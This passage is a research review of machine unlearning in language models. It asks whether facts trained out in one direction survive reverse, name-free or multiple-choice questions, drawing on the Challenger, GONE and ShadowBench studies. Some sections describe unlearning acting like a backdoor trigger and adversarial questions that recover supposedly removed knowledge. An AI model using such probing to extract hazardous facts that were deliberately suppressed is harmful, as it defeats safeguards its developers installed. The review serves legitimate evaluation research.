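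Kim and colleagues trained models with 206 million parameters from scratch on 1,000 invented families of ten people. For half of the families, the training data included every husband, wife, parent, child and sibling relationship. For the other half, it left out who each child's father and mother were, although the models could work this out from the statements about sons and daughters.

All 27 models learned the training data perfectly, but whether they could name the missing parents depended on weight decay, a setting that shrinks a model's weights during training. With weight decay below 1.0, the models consistently failed. At higher settings, some runs were almost always right and others still failed. Developers of large language models commonly use about 0.1.

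The researchers then looked for bilinear relations inside one model that had succeeded and one that had failed. They fitted a matrix for each relation to the hidden states from 125 families, then tested it on 125 others. In the best middle layer of the successful model, the matrices identified the right relative more than 95 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. The transpose of the husband matrix also identified wives well. Neither test worked in the failed model.

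Coda-Forno and colleagues show how much this may depend on the training set-up. They also trained small models from scratch on 40,000 statements about made-up entities, leaving out only 200 reversed statements. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction still got almost none of the missing statements right, despite the thousands of reversible facts in their training data.

Kim and colleagues' editing experiment comes closer to unlearning. They fine-tuned part of a single layer to change a woman's husband to another man with the same family name, and made 50 such edits per model. They then asked for the new husband's wife, the father of the woman's children, and the new husband's sons and daughters. Nearly every edit succeeded in the direction they had trained. The change usually carried over to the other questions in models with the bilinear structure, but almost never in models without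 it. Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear matrices accounted for 94 percent of the variation in how well edits carried over.

This result partly answers the objection about training data. The training data included the facts in the edited families in both directions, so the models could have stored each direction separately. In some of these families, editing one direction still changed the other.

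However, the measure of carry-over averages the question about the wife with the questions about the children. The reported results also don't show whether the model stopped naming the woman as her *former* husband's wife, which would be the closest equivalent to testing a reverse answer after unlearning. Kim and colleagues have not looked for the structure in large pretrained models, and they doubt that such models store all knowledge in one form. In the BAKE results, edits to ordinary models almost never carried over, which suggests that the structure may be uncommon in those models.

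### Availability and reachability in diffusion models

A defender of the single-link view could reply that ordinary edits change how a model gets from a name to a fact, not the fact itself. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, draw a similar distinction for masked diffusion models, which generate text by filling in blanks. They separate availability, whether the model can compute a reverse answer at all, from reachability, whether a particular question activates the edit.

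Researchers first traced how the 8-billion-parameter model LLaDA looks up a fact. They hid the subject so that the model could no longer give the answer, then restored the model's original internal states a few layers at a time. Restoring the early layers at the subject's position recovered about 94 percent of the probability that the answer had lost. The first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the model's representation of the visible entity, and the next eight layers use this mixture as a key to look up the fact. When the object is visible and the subject is hidden, the same layers look up the fact with a different key.

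An edit to one of these layers adds a correction to its weight matrix W:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + (z^{*} - W \bar{k}) \, \hat{k}^{\top}$$

In this formula, k̄ is the average key for the questions the edit is meant to cover, z* is the output the layer should give for that key, and k̂ is a vector scaled so that k̂ᵀk̄ = 1. A question with key k receives a fraction k̂ᵀk of the correction. Over 1,000 edits, this fraction averaged about 0.6 for rewordings of the forward statement but 0.08 for reverse questions. Adding a second correction, based on the reverse key, raised the average for reverse questions to 0.56.

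The reverse scores on BAKE follow the same pattern:

| Edit | LLaDA-8B | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, relation fully visible | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, relation sometimes partly hidden | 63.2% | 83.6% |

A model scores a point here if it gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. This is easier than producing the new answer unaided, which is why the unedited models score above zero.

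The two-sided edit works, but it counts against a strict version of the one-link view. If both directions used one link, changing it from the forward side should have changed the reverse score, but the score hardly moved in either model. The researchers fixed this by installing a separate value for each direction. The two directions share the layers that look up facts, but this experiment gives no evidence that they share the stored content.

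The theory of masked diffusion models from Jeon and colleagues supports only a narrower kind of sharing. In this theory, the model uses the same weight to predict A from B whether the blank comes before or after B, so word order affects only how strongly the blank attends to B. Predicting B from A still uses a different weight.

Guo and colleagues' yes-or-no questions also test recognition. The forward-only edit left the reverse scores in the table almost unchanged, but it raised the share of "yes" answers to reversed statements from 30.6 to 38.9 percent in LLaDA and from 18.2 to 32.1 percent in Dream. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions name both entities, so a forward edit can change the answers without any reverse link. The edited models may also just have become more likely to answer "yes" in general.

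### What the view predicts for an unlearned model

Suppose that a model could answer the Challenger question in both directions before forward-only unlearning. The two views then predict the following:

| What unlearning damages | Forward recall | Reverse recall | Recognition in both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single link | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Only access from the name to the single link | Falls | Survives | Survives |
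| The forward one of two separate associations | Falls | Survives | Can survive |

If the model could still recognize the answer among several options, that would show that unlearning had left some of the information in place, but not that the model had stored the fact only once. A model with two associations could lose the one from "Challenger" to "73 seconds" and still use the other to connect "73 seconds", when it appears as an option, to the shuttle.

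The one-link view differs from others in predicting that a model trained to unlearn a fact in one direction will lose recall and recognition of it in both, while still doing well on multiple-choice questions about other facts. A supporter of separate storage could reply that the training happened to damage both associations. That reply would be less convincing if facts with larger forward losses also had larger reverse losses.

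Another useful test would use facts that the model could recall only in the forward direction before unlearning. If the two directions are stored separately, such a fact has only a forward association, so destroying it should also remove the model's ability to recognise the answer. If the model could still recognise the answer, unlearning probably blocked access to the fact without removing it.

Recognition scores would help interpret the Challenger test by Peleg and colleagues, in which one unlearning method left all 25 reverse answers in place and another left only one. On the one-link view, the first method blocked access from the name and the second damaged the links, so the two models should differ sharply on multiple-choice questions. The test doesn't check this prediction because its reverse questions are open-ended or fill-in-the-blank, which measure recall.

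No published study seems to have given an unlearned model multiple-choice reverse questions. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for unlearning facts about 200 famous people, includes multiple-choice questions and reverse questions as separate kinds among its nine kinds of adversarial test.

Related tests suggest that recognition often outlasts recall after unlearning, though not in every format. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that models kept the most knowledge on multiple-choice questions but lost more on true-or-false questions, which also require only recognition. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), forgotten facts were often easier to recover through questions that chain several facts together than through simple ones. The paper concludes that unlearning mainly suppresses the direct routes to a fact and has little effect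 on deeper relations. This is consistent with unlearning damaging access to a stored fact, but chained questions differ from training questions in much more than direction.

A low multiple-choice score can be misleading too. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested unlearned versions of LLaVA, a model that takes images as well as text. When these models got a forget-set question wrong with the options in their original order, they got it right in every other order tested 25 percent of the time. For a model retrained without the forget set, the figure was 6 percent. A recognition test for reverse answers would therefore need to shuffle the options and compare the unlearned model with one that had never learned the fact.

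## The view that unlearning only blocks questions that name the entity

On this view, unlearning teaches the model to respond to a cue, usually the entity's name, with a refusal, a wrong answer or gibberish. A model trained to unlearn facts about Challenger would still answer "Which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?" because the question doesn't contain the name. This would happen whether the model stores the fact as one link for both directions or as a separate link for each, so a correct reverse answer may be better evidence about the unlearning method than about how the model stores facts.

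### Why a cue can satisfy the training objective

In forward-only unlearning, every forget question names the entity. If the retain questions never do, the name separates the two sets perfectly. Suppose that training only adds a disturbance d to the model's hidden state whenever the name appears:

$$h_\theta(x) = h_0(x) + g(x)\,d, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ contains the name} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

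If d is large enough to spoil the answer, the forget loss is low. On the retain questions g is 0, so the model answers them exactly as the original did. The objective doesn't favour removing the fact over learning this rule. Because g is also 0 on a reverse question, the view predicts that the probability of every reverse answer will be unchanged.

Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, make the general case by comparing unlearning to a backdoor attack, in which someone tampers with training data so that a trigger word makes the model misbehave. They argue that unlearning accidentally turns words from the forget set into triggers. To test this, they made a 7-billion-parameter model unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, using texts that often mention SARS-CoV-2. They then replaced one wrong option in unrelated multiple-choice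 questions with "SARS-CoV-2". Accuracy was 19 percent lower than the original model's after unlearning with RMU and 51 percent lower after unlearning with one version of NPO.

*LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) also suggests that individual words influence unlearning. Training only on keywords extracted from the forget texts produced most of the unlearning effect.

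Dang and colleagues conclude that unlearning hides knowledge. Their experiment shows that a word from the forget set can cause wrong answers about other things, but a reverse question asks about the forgotten fact without using the word. They also found that adding random noise to the retain side of training restored, on average, 66 percent of the accuracy lost with RMU and two of its variants. Scores on the hazardous questions stayed about as low as before, so sensitivity to a single word can't be the only reason they are low.

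### RMU and the capitalised name

The clearest example of a cue comes from RMU, the method that left all 25 reverse answers in place in the Challenger test. Peleg and colleagues trained a model with RMU on forward questions only, then asked it ten harmless questions that used the word "Challenger" in other senses, such as the ocean trench Challenger Deep. The model produced gibberish every time. When they wrote "challenger" in lower case, it gave plausible but often wrong answers. For example, it repeated fragments such as "in the year" when asked which carmaker produces the Challenger, but correctly answered "Dodge" when the question used the lower-case spelling.

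A language model uses different tokens for the capitalised and lower-case words. RMU seems to have tied the scrambled hidden states to the capitalised form, and Peleg and colleagues call the result a token-level filter.

They used the lower-case spelling only in the harmless questions, so it is unknown whether asking when the "challenger" broke apart would bring back "73 seconds". Their indirect questions come close to this test. One asks how many seconds into the flight the January 1986 disaster happened, which has the same answer but doesn't name the shuttle. Direct questions recovered 4 percent of the facts from the RMU model, and adding indirect questions raised this to 80 percent. The model still had to produce the property, so leaving out the name was enough to recover most of the facts.

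The same comparison counts against the view for NPO and PDU. Adding indirect questions raised the figure only from 16 to 28 percent with NPO and from 12 to 24 percent with PDU. The RMU result shows that these questions can draw out at least 76 percent of the facts, so a model that had only learned to react to the name should have answered many more of them. Yet NPO and PDU each left 92 percent of the reverse answers in place, so reversing the question mattered much more with these methods than omitting the name.

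### ShadowBench

Earlier tests had also left out the entity's name. *Breaking Chains* (2024) used questions such as "What is the birthplace of Tesla's CEO?", which a model can answer by first working out that the CEO is Elon Musk. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) introduced a much larger benchmark built around this kind of inference, with about 7,000 questions on 481 technology figures, tennis players and actors.

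Each question describes a person without naming them and offers four other descriptions, one of which fits the same person. For example, a question might describe the founder of Blue Origin, and the right option would be the founder of Amazon. The model has to work out that the first description refers to Jeff Bezos, which amounts to answering a reverse question. Maharjan and Liu replaced names and pronouns with "the subject" and checked by hand that each description fitted only one person. They chose wrong options about people of the same gender and a similar period, because models had used such clues to rule out options.

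Even without unlearning, models did worse when the question left out the name. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that writes out its reasoning, scored 74 percent on questions about famous technology figures when the name was included and 62 percent when it was not.

For their main unlearning test, Maharjan and Liu generated 300 question-answer pairs about Elon Musk, with instructions to name him in each. They kept only the ShadowBench questions that the original model had answered correctly by identifying Musk, so the scores start at 100 percent by design. These are the results with NPO:

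| Measure | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap with the right answer, direct questions about Musk (ROUGE) | 0.311 | 0.112 | 0.288 | 0.130 |
| ShadowBench accuracy on Musk | 100% | 64.9% | 100% | 35.0% |
| Reasoning traces that name Musk | 100% | 92.2% | 100% | 36.4% |
| ShadowBench accuracy on people to retain | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 36.5% |
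| Perplexity on general questions (lower is better) | 5.0 | 34.2 | 4.7 | 82.3 |

After unlearning, Qwen still named Musk in most of its reasoning traces (93.5 percent with gradient ascent and 89.6 percent with gradient difference). In one trace, it worked out who had founded the Boring Company, named Musk, and then picked the option about his role in SolarCity.

Llama named Musk much less often, and almost never with the other two methods. But its accuracy fell just as far on people it was supposed to remember, and its general ability got much worse. Maharjan and Liu chose the training run that made the direct answers least likely among those that kept perplexity on general questions below about 100. A milder NPO run on Llama raised that perplexity only to 11, but it is not in the main results. The difference between Qwen and Llama may therefore partly reflect how aggressively each was trained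 to forget.

### What the Musk results can support

The direct score is weak evidence of forgetting. ROUGE measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, and Qwen scored only 0.311 before unlearning. After unlearning, the score also fell on questions about people Qwen was meant to remember, from 0.272 to 0.102, and on general questions, from 0.227 to 0.126. In a milder NPO run, the score on questions about Musk had already fallen to 0.100, although the right answers were barely less likely than before. The drop may therefore reflect a change in how Qwen writes its answers.

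Perplexity, which rises as the right answer becomes less likely, gives better evidence. It rose from 2.5 to 2,531 on direct questions about Musk, and from 3.2 to 466 on direct questions about people the model was meant to remember. NPO suppressed the forward answers about Musk, but it also suppressed many other answers.

The ShadowBench score, by contrast, can overstate what a model knows. Guessing among the four options would score 25 percent, and elimination could raise that. The prompt also tells the model to identify the person behind each option, so the model can match two descriptions by answering two reverse questions, without recalling any property from Musk's name. A high score is good evidence that reverse knowledge survived, but not that forward knowledge did.

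The 92.2 percent figure is closer to a measure of recall, since Musk's name is not in the question. But the prompt explicitly asks for an identification, so the model is not bringing up the name unprompted. The figure also counts against the simplest version of the view, that the name alone triggers the block. If it did, the model should fail once it has written "Elon Musk" in its reasoning, but its accuracy was only 11 points lower than on people it was meant to retain. A defender could reply that the model reacts to a name only when it appears in the user's question, as it did in training.

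### Forbidding the name

Maharjan and Liu also tested whether the model uses the name it writes down. They took 50 questions that Qwen had answered correctly and told it not to mention the person's name in its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 100 to 63 percent, and they conclude that the name helps the model get from one fact to another.

They do not say whether they ran this test on the original model or an unlearned one. They report it among the unlearning results, but describe the questions only as ones Qwen3 answered correctly with reasoning. If it was the original model, the result shows how Qwen normally connects facts and is not evidence about what unlearning left behind. If it was an unlearned model, the result counts against the view, because keeping a harmful cue out of the reasoning should have helped if the view were right.

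The test also lacks a control. All 50 answers were right to begin with, so any disruption could only lower the score. Forbidding some other word would have shown how much of the drop came from having any word forbidden.

### Famous and obscure people

Maharjan and Liu repeated the NPO test on Qwen with famous and obscure people from all three fields:

| Field | Famous: accuracy | Famous: named in trace | Obscure: accuracy | Obscure: named in trace |
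|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 64.9% | 92.2% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Tennis | 79.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 0% |
| Acting | 36.6% | 76.7% | 62.5% | 0% |

The technology result for famous people is the same as the Musk result, so most of the detailed evidence is about Musk, who is very famous. For obscure people, Maharjan and Liu suggest that the model links two properties directly, without going through the name.

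That explanation depends on how often Qwen named these people before unlearning, which the paper does not report. If the questions met the same condition as those about Musk, Qwen had named the obscure people every time, and NPO removed all of those reverse answers. The cue-blocking view predicts that they would survive. If Qwen had never named these people, the zeros are not evidence about unlearning. In both cases, Qwen would probably have failed an open reverse question after unlearning, even though it could still pick the right option.

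### Aliases and descriptions

In one example from *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, RMU and SimNPO (a simpler form of NPO) still answered "Hsiao Yun-Hwa" when asked for the full name of a leadership author born in Taipei on 11 May 1991. The paper treats this question as a rewording of one in the forget set, so training had apparently covered the reverse direction, and the name's absence from the question can't explain why the answer survived.

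Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, tested name-free prompts more systematically. They made Llama-3.1-8B unlearn 11 real people, then measured how often its responses still gave away information about them:

| Prompt | Original model | ReGLU | ERUF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a profile of the person | 77.1% | 54.6% | 12.9% |
| Uses only an alias | 88.9% | 93.9% | 22.5% |
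| Uses only a description | 69.7% | 81.8% | 21.3% |

ReGLU, an existing method that changes a model's internal representations, gives mixed evidence for the cue-blocking view. It reduced leakage when prompts asked directly for a profile, but not when they used an alias or a description, which fits the view. However, the share of responses to description prompts that contained the person's name or alias fell from 18.8 to 4.0 percent. That measure is closer to a reverse answer, and its drop does not fit the view. ReGLU also raised perplexity on harmless text by 51 percent, so some of the change may be general damage to the model.

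ERUF, Mahmood and colleagues' own method, shows that a blocking mechanism need not depend on the name. It first finds a direction in the model's internal states that distinguishes prompts about the person from other prompts. A gate then weakens that part of the state, with a strength of

$$\sigma\big(1.6\,(z - 3)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1, and z measures how strongly the state points in the person's direction, in standard deviations above average. At z = 0 the gate works at less than 1 percent of full strength, and at z = 5 it works at 96 percent. Finally, ERUF trains the model's weights to reproduce the effect, while also penalising the person's name in the output.

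The cue that triggers the gate can come from a description as well as a name, so a method can block questions that don't name the entity without erasing the fact. ERUF also suppressed answers about some related musicians whom the model was supposed to retain, so its cue was not specific to one person.

### Methods that also lower reverse answers

The simple rule that only the name triggers a disturbance cannot explain the results for JensUn++, a refusal-based successor to JensUn from Peleg and colleagues. After forward-only training, the JensUn++ model kept only 4 percent of the reverse answers, yet it fluently answered all ten harmless questions containing "Challenger". The PDU model also answered all ten fluently, but it kept most of the reverse answers. A model's reaction to the bare name therefore does not predict what happens to its reverse answers.

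GradDiff also removed most reverse answers, but general damage to the model may explain part of that loss. After GradDiff, the model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 86 to 64 percent, and it often answered the harmless questions incoherently whether or not "Challenger" was capitalized. JensUn++ did no such damage, and the model scored 87 percent on the same general-knowledge questions.

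A defender of the view could say that JensUn++ reacts to a broader cue, such as any question about the shuttle. This fits several of its results. The model revealed none of the facts on indirect questions, which leave out the name. It also got every question about the shuttle's other history wrong, although the original model answered 44 percent of them correctly. It refused to say when the Challenger first flew. But it did as well as the original on questions about unrelated subjects that copied the wording of the forget questions.

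The broader version explains more results but predicts less, because a narrow cue should leave reverse answers in place and a broad one should remove them. It fits either result unless a tester identifies the cue beforehand, for example by asking reverse questions about facts that the model was supposed to keep. If JensUn++ also refused to say which space shuttle first flew in 1983, it would be blocking the topic. If it answered "Challenger" to that question but not to the one about the 73 seconds, a block on the whole topic could not explain the difference.

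## How much reverse knowledge survives forward-only unlearning

The most direct measurements come from two studies published in 2026. Both made models unlearn facts using only forward questions, then asked reverse questions. Depending on the method and the model, anything from almost none to all of the reverse answers survived. (The ShadowBench results for Elon Musk also depend on a reverse step, but the scores mix it with other reasoning.)

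### The Challenger test

Peleg and colleagues built SUITE around four subjects, but they report forward-only training for just one, the Challenger disaster. They extracted the 25 facts about the disaster with Gemini 3 Pro and checked them with ChatGPT and by hand. The direct and reverse questions cover the same facts.

The forget set contained the 25 direct questions in 16 wordings each, or 400 training examples. The retain set contained 125 questions about five related subjects, including the loss of the shuttle Columbia and the Apollo 1 fire. One language model wrote the training wordings and another wrote the test wordings, so that the results would not depend on a particular writing style.

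Each test question came in 15 wordings: ten paraphrases and five fill-in-the-blank sentences. The researchers gave the model each wording with and without some retain questions in front of it, and used another language model to judge the answers. A fact counted as known if any of these prompts drew it out. These are the results for Llama-3.2-3B:

| Method | Facts known, direct | Facts known, reverse | Retain questions correct | MMLU | Answer quality |
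|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 92% | 100% | 51.1% | 58.0% | – |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 46.9% | 57.2% | 48.5 |
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 40.8% | 56.7% | 41.3 |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 39.5% | 57.3% | 38.9 |
| JensUn | 0% | 12% | 45.7% | 58.3% | 46.0 |
| GradDiff | 0% | 8% | 23.8% | 56.8% | 37.5 |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 47.1% | 58.5% | 45.0 |

The retain questions cover related subjects, general knowledge, unrelated questions phrased like the forget questions, and other uses of the word "Challenger". MMLU is a standard multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. To measure answer quality, a judge compared each model's answers with the original model's on 100 ordinary requests. A score of 50 means the two were equally good.

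RMU, NPO and PDU left 23 to 25 of the reverse answers in place, while JensUn, GradDiff and JensUn++ left one to three. The gap between these two groups is far too large to be chance, but methods within each group differ by only one or two facts. Peleg and colleagues report no repeated runs, and the test covers one small model and one subject.

General damage to the model can't explain why some methods removed the reverse answers and others didn't. NPO and PDU lost more of the retain answers than JensUn and JensUn++ did, yet they kept almost all of the reverse answers. Only GradDiff kept few reverse answers and also had heavy losses elsewhere. Those losses barely show up in MMLU, where GradDiff's score fell by 1.2 points, even though the share of retain questions it answered correctly fell by more than half.

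### One answer to 25 questions

The reverse questions in SUITE ask which event or vehicle a fact belongs to, so nearly all of them have the same answer, "Challenger". This probably explains why the original model did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, the opposite of what the reversal curse would suggest. NASA lost only two space shuttles, so a model that linked a question to a lost shuttle could guess correctly half the time.

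Some questions also contain clues that have little to do with the fact being tested. One question asks for the shuttle on whose final flight Barbara Morgan was Christa McAuliffe's backup. A model could answer it using only the fact that McAuliffe died on the Challenger, with no information about Morgan.

The 25 questions therefore provide much less evidence than 25 independent tests would. A model that still answers "Challenger" whenever a question describes a lost shuttle will pass nearly all of them, and one that has learned to refuse such questions will fail nearly all. That may be why every method scored either above 90 percent or below 15 percent.

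The scoring rule also makes the percentages look higher than the model's typical performance. Each fact had about 30 chances to appear. If every prompt drew it out independently with probability p, the chance that the fact would count as known is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{30}.$$

With p = 0.08, this comes to 0.92. NPO's reverse score of 92 percent could arise even if the model answered only 8 percent of the prompts correctly. Real prompts about the same fact are not independent, so the true rate is probably higher. The direct questions scored 16 percent under the same test, which corresponds to a p of about 0.006, so a large gap between the directions remains.

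The retain questions in the prompt, which Peleg and colleagues added to encourage the model to answer, may also have helped. Some of SUITE's retain questions are about the Challenger's earlier history or things like Challenger Deep, so a prompt may already have contained the answer to the reverse question. The paper doesn't specify which retain questions went into the prompts or give separate scores for prompts without them.

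This kind of priming is unlikely to explain the RMU result, because the RMU model produced gibberish when given the capitalised name. It might have raised the scores for NPO and PDU, but it can't have been enough on its own, since NPO's reverse score fell to zero on the same test once the researchers added reverse questions to the training data.

The judge also counts gibberish as forgetting, which lowers the scores for some methods. Models unlearned with GradDiff and JensUn often respond to forget questions with broken or repetitive text, so their low reverse scores show only that they didn't give the name, not that they responded sensibly.

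### Facts from Wikidata

In *GONE*, Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026) used facts with many different answers. They took the facts from Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as triples, and covered relations such as a country's capital, a film's director and a person's university. They trained on direct questions only. Their tests included 180 direct questions and 110 reverse questions, which they call inverse probes, so the two scores do not cover exactly the same facts.

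Varied answers remove the main weakness of the Challenger test but introduce another. Many of these relations are many-to-one (millions of people are citizens of the same country, for example), so the instructions for writing reverse questions allowed a description of the entity. A question asking for a citizen of France could add that she discovered radium, which identifies Marie Curie on its own. A model could answer such a question correctly even if it had completely forgotten her citizenship.

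The study measures answers with ROUGE-L recall, a version of the ROUGE score in which shared words count only if they appear in the same order:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the right answer}}$$

This gives credit for answers that are partly right by accident. If the right answer were "Space Shuttle Challenger", the wrong answer "Space Shuttle Columbia" would score two thirds.

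Dahal and colleagues then report "unlearning efficacy", which is 1 minus the average recall. The original model already scores above zero on this measure because it gets some questions wrong, so efficacy after unlearning has to be compared with that starting value. On LLaMA-3 8B, for example, NPO raised reverse efficacy from 0.096 to 0.209. The table below converts the scores back into recall. "Other facts" are those the model was supposed to keep about the same entities, such as where a person was born.

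| Method | LLaMA-3 8B: direct | Reverse | Other facts | Mistral 7B: direct | Reverse | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.926 | 0.904 | 0.728 | 0.747 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.765 | 0.764 | 0.746 | 0.015 | 0.678 | 0.834 |
| NPO | 0.365 | 0.791 | 0.938 | 0.008 | 0.270 | 0.717 |
| UL-DPO | 0.372 | 0.634 | 0.783 | 0.167 | 0.402 | 0.725 |
| NEDS | 0.000 | 0.275 | 0.698 | 0.000 | 0.438 | 0.839 |
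| AlphaEdit | 0.513 | 0.711 | 0.514 | 0.169 | 0.575 | 0.369 |
| WISE | 0.676 | 0.555 | 0.591 | 0.242 | 0.303 | 0.222 |
| Instruction only | 0.000 | 0.321 | 0.273 | 0.019 | 0.468 | 0.606 |

Reverse knowledge survived most clearly under gradient ascent on Mistral. The method removed nearly all direct answers, including answers to reworded questions, while reverse recall rose slightly from 0.636 to 0.678. The rise probably doesn't mean the model learned anything, because recall on the other facts rose too, and longer responses can raise this score since extra words aren't penalized. In the fill-in-the-blank results, direct recall fell from 0.716 to 0.032, while reverse recall fell only from 0.696 to 0.604.

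On LLaMA, NPO cut direct recall by more than half but reduced reverse recall only from 0.904 to 0.791. On Mistral, reverse recall fell much further, from 0.636 to 0.270. General damage to the model doesn't readily explain that loss, since recall of the other facts didn't fall. Like the JensUn++ result in the Challenger test, the loss is evidence against the view that each direction is stored separately.

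NEDS is Dahal and colleagues' own method. It combines NPO with ordinary training on up to ten related facts for each forgotten one:

$$L_{\text{NEDS}} = L_{\text{NPO}} + \lambda \sum_{n} w_n \left[-\log p_\theta(y_n \mid x_n)\right]$$

Here x_n and y_n are the question and answer for a related fact, w_n is its weight, and λ sets how much the related facts count in total. The researchers find these facts by following links in the database and choosing those closest in meaning. NEDS had the lowest reverse recall on LLaMA, at 0.275. On Mistral its reverse recall was 0.438, and plain NPO removed more of the reverse answers.

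WISE, an editing method, lowered reverse recall on LLaMA more than it lowered direct recall. But it also made the models forget many of the facts they were supposed to keep, especially Mistral, whose recall of those facts fell from 0.653 to 0.222. WISE's low reverse scores are probably due in large part to general damage to the models.

The last row helps in interpreting the others because its method changes no weights. It only adds a prompt stating that the model's knowledge about the entity has been removed and that the model must refuse questions about it. On LLaMA, this reduced reverse recall from 0.904 to 0.321, and the model refused 71.5 percent of the time, even though all of its knowledge was still there. A low reverse score therefore can't by itself show that unlearning has erased a fact.

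### Inconsistencies in the GONE results

An appendix to the GONE paper reports the average probability of the right answers, which changed little after unlearning. With NPO on LLaMA, it fell from 0.943 to 0.884 for direct questions and from 0.920 to 0.873 for reverse questions. By this measure, NPO affected the two directions about equally, although direct recall fell five times as far as reverse recall.

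The two kinds of result may be compatible. The paper calls the probabilities token-level, which suggests that they are averaged over the tokens of each answer. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of the first token in a four-token answer to 0.1 but leaves each of the other three at 0.98 once the first is in place. The average is still 0.76, but the model will rarely start the answer. If this happened, unlearning mainly suppressed the first token.

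That explanation does not work for gradient ascent. This method trains the model to make the answers it should forget less likely, but the appendix reports that their average probability rose from 0.943 to 0.995. Dahal and colleagues attribute the pattern to catastrophic forgetting of the facts the model should have kept, but the probability of the answers for those facts also rose, from 0.916 to 0.953.

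The NEDS results are also inconsistent. NEDS left no direct recall on LLaMA in the main results, but in a separate experiment on how well it tolerates badly chosen related facts, the standard version left a direct recall of 0.938, slightly above the original model's score in the main results. The paper does not explain the difference. These inconsistencies all concern LLaMA, so the Mistral results may be more reliable, but the appendix has no similar check on them.

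### An earlier sign of the problem

In RWKU (2024), Jin and colleagues tried nine kinds of adversarial question on unlearned models. Reverse questions were among the four kinds that drew out the most information, along with multiple-choice questions, questions that began with a command to answer, and questions that ended with an affirmative phrase.

RWKU doesn't isolate the effect of direction, though. For most methods, the researchers trained on whole passages about each person, which the original model had written itself. A passage can mention a person's name after a property as well as before it, so the training probably covered both directions to some extent. The result shows that reverse questions can get past unlearning, but not how much forward-only training leaves behind. (Dahal and colleagues call GONE the only benchmark to test inverse relations on real-world knowledge, but RWKU's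 reverse questions came first.)

One of the methods in RWKU comes closer to forward-only unlearning. The researchers had the model write questions about each person, then trained it to refuse them. When they updated all of the weights of LLaMA3 8B, the scores changed as follows:

| Type of test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 76.4 | 13.4 |
| Nine kinds of adversarial question, combined | 77.7 | 22.8 |
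| Fill-in-the-blank sentences | 85.9 | 72.7 |

This method resisted the adversarial questions best, but the model could still complete most of the sentences, so it had mainly learned to refuse questions. The Challenger test partly guards against this because it includes fill-in-the-blank sentences in both directions. JensUn++ kept only one reverse answer even with these sentences included, so it had learned more than to refuse questions.

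TOFU's invented authors would allow a cleaner test, but its standard tests use reworded questions and do not require identifying an author from a set of attributes. Using invented people would also make it easy to give every reverse question a different answer.

### Why the methods differ

The existing comparisons change the forget loss, the retain loss, the learning rate and sometimes the set of trained weights together. General damage isn't the only cause, since it explains neither the JensUn++ result in the Challenger test nor the NPO result on Mistral. No experiment has isolated the other possible causes after forward-only training.

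How much reverse knowledge survives may depend on whether the loss trains the model to give a replacement response. JensUn and JensUn++ train the model towards the same refusal for all 25 questions, while NPO lowers the probability of each forgotten answer. A model that learns to begin with "No" or "Unfortunately" whenever a question concerns the disaster will also begin that way when the right answer is "Challenger". Lowering the probability of "73 seconds" doesn't directly make the model less likely to answer "Challenger".

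JensUn++ is designed to make the refusal especially hard to avoid. It puts half of each example's weight on the first token. In half of the training cases, it starts with part of the forgotten answer and trains the model to switch to the refusal. Some evidence suggests that refusals spread to other questions. JensUn's output contained "No" in six of ten answers to harmless questions with the word "Challenger", and in two of ten when the word was in lower case.

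The other results give this explanation only mixed support. GradDiff has no refusal target, but it still removed most of the reverse answers, perhaps because of the damage it did to the model. In GONE, UL-DPO trains the model to prefer another response, such as a refusal, to the forgotten answer. It left less reverse recall than NPO on LLaMA but more on Mistral.

Whether reverse answers survive may depend more on how broadly the model forgets than on the type of loss used. Models unlearned with GradDiff, JensUn or JensUn++ got every question about the shuttle's other history wrong, while those unlearned with NPO still answered 16 percent correctly and those unlearned with PDU 12 percent. The first three methods were also the ones that removed the reverse answers.

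RMU is the exception. The RMU model answered none of the history questions but all of the reverse ones, which fits its reaction to the capitalised name, since that name appears only in the history questions. The pattern across the other five methods suggests that reverse answers disappear along with the whole topic, not fact by fact. However, this pattern rests on small numbers, as the gap between 0 and 16 percent is only four questions.

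Broad suppression has a cost, which *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* puts in mathematical terms. Suppose that a model retrained without the forget set would give a certain group of answers a total probability of ρ, while unlearning holds that group to at most α. If α is smaller than ρ, the unlearned model must differ from the retrained one by at least

$$\rho - \alpha$$

in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any group of answers. If a retrained model would answer "Challenger" with probability 0.9 when asked which shuttle first flew in 1983, and unlearning holds that answer to 0.1, the error is at least 0.8. A method that lowers reverse scores by suppressing the name everywhere will get such questions wrong. SUITE doesn't measure this cost because its questions about the shuttle's history name the shuttle.

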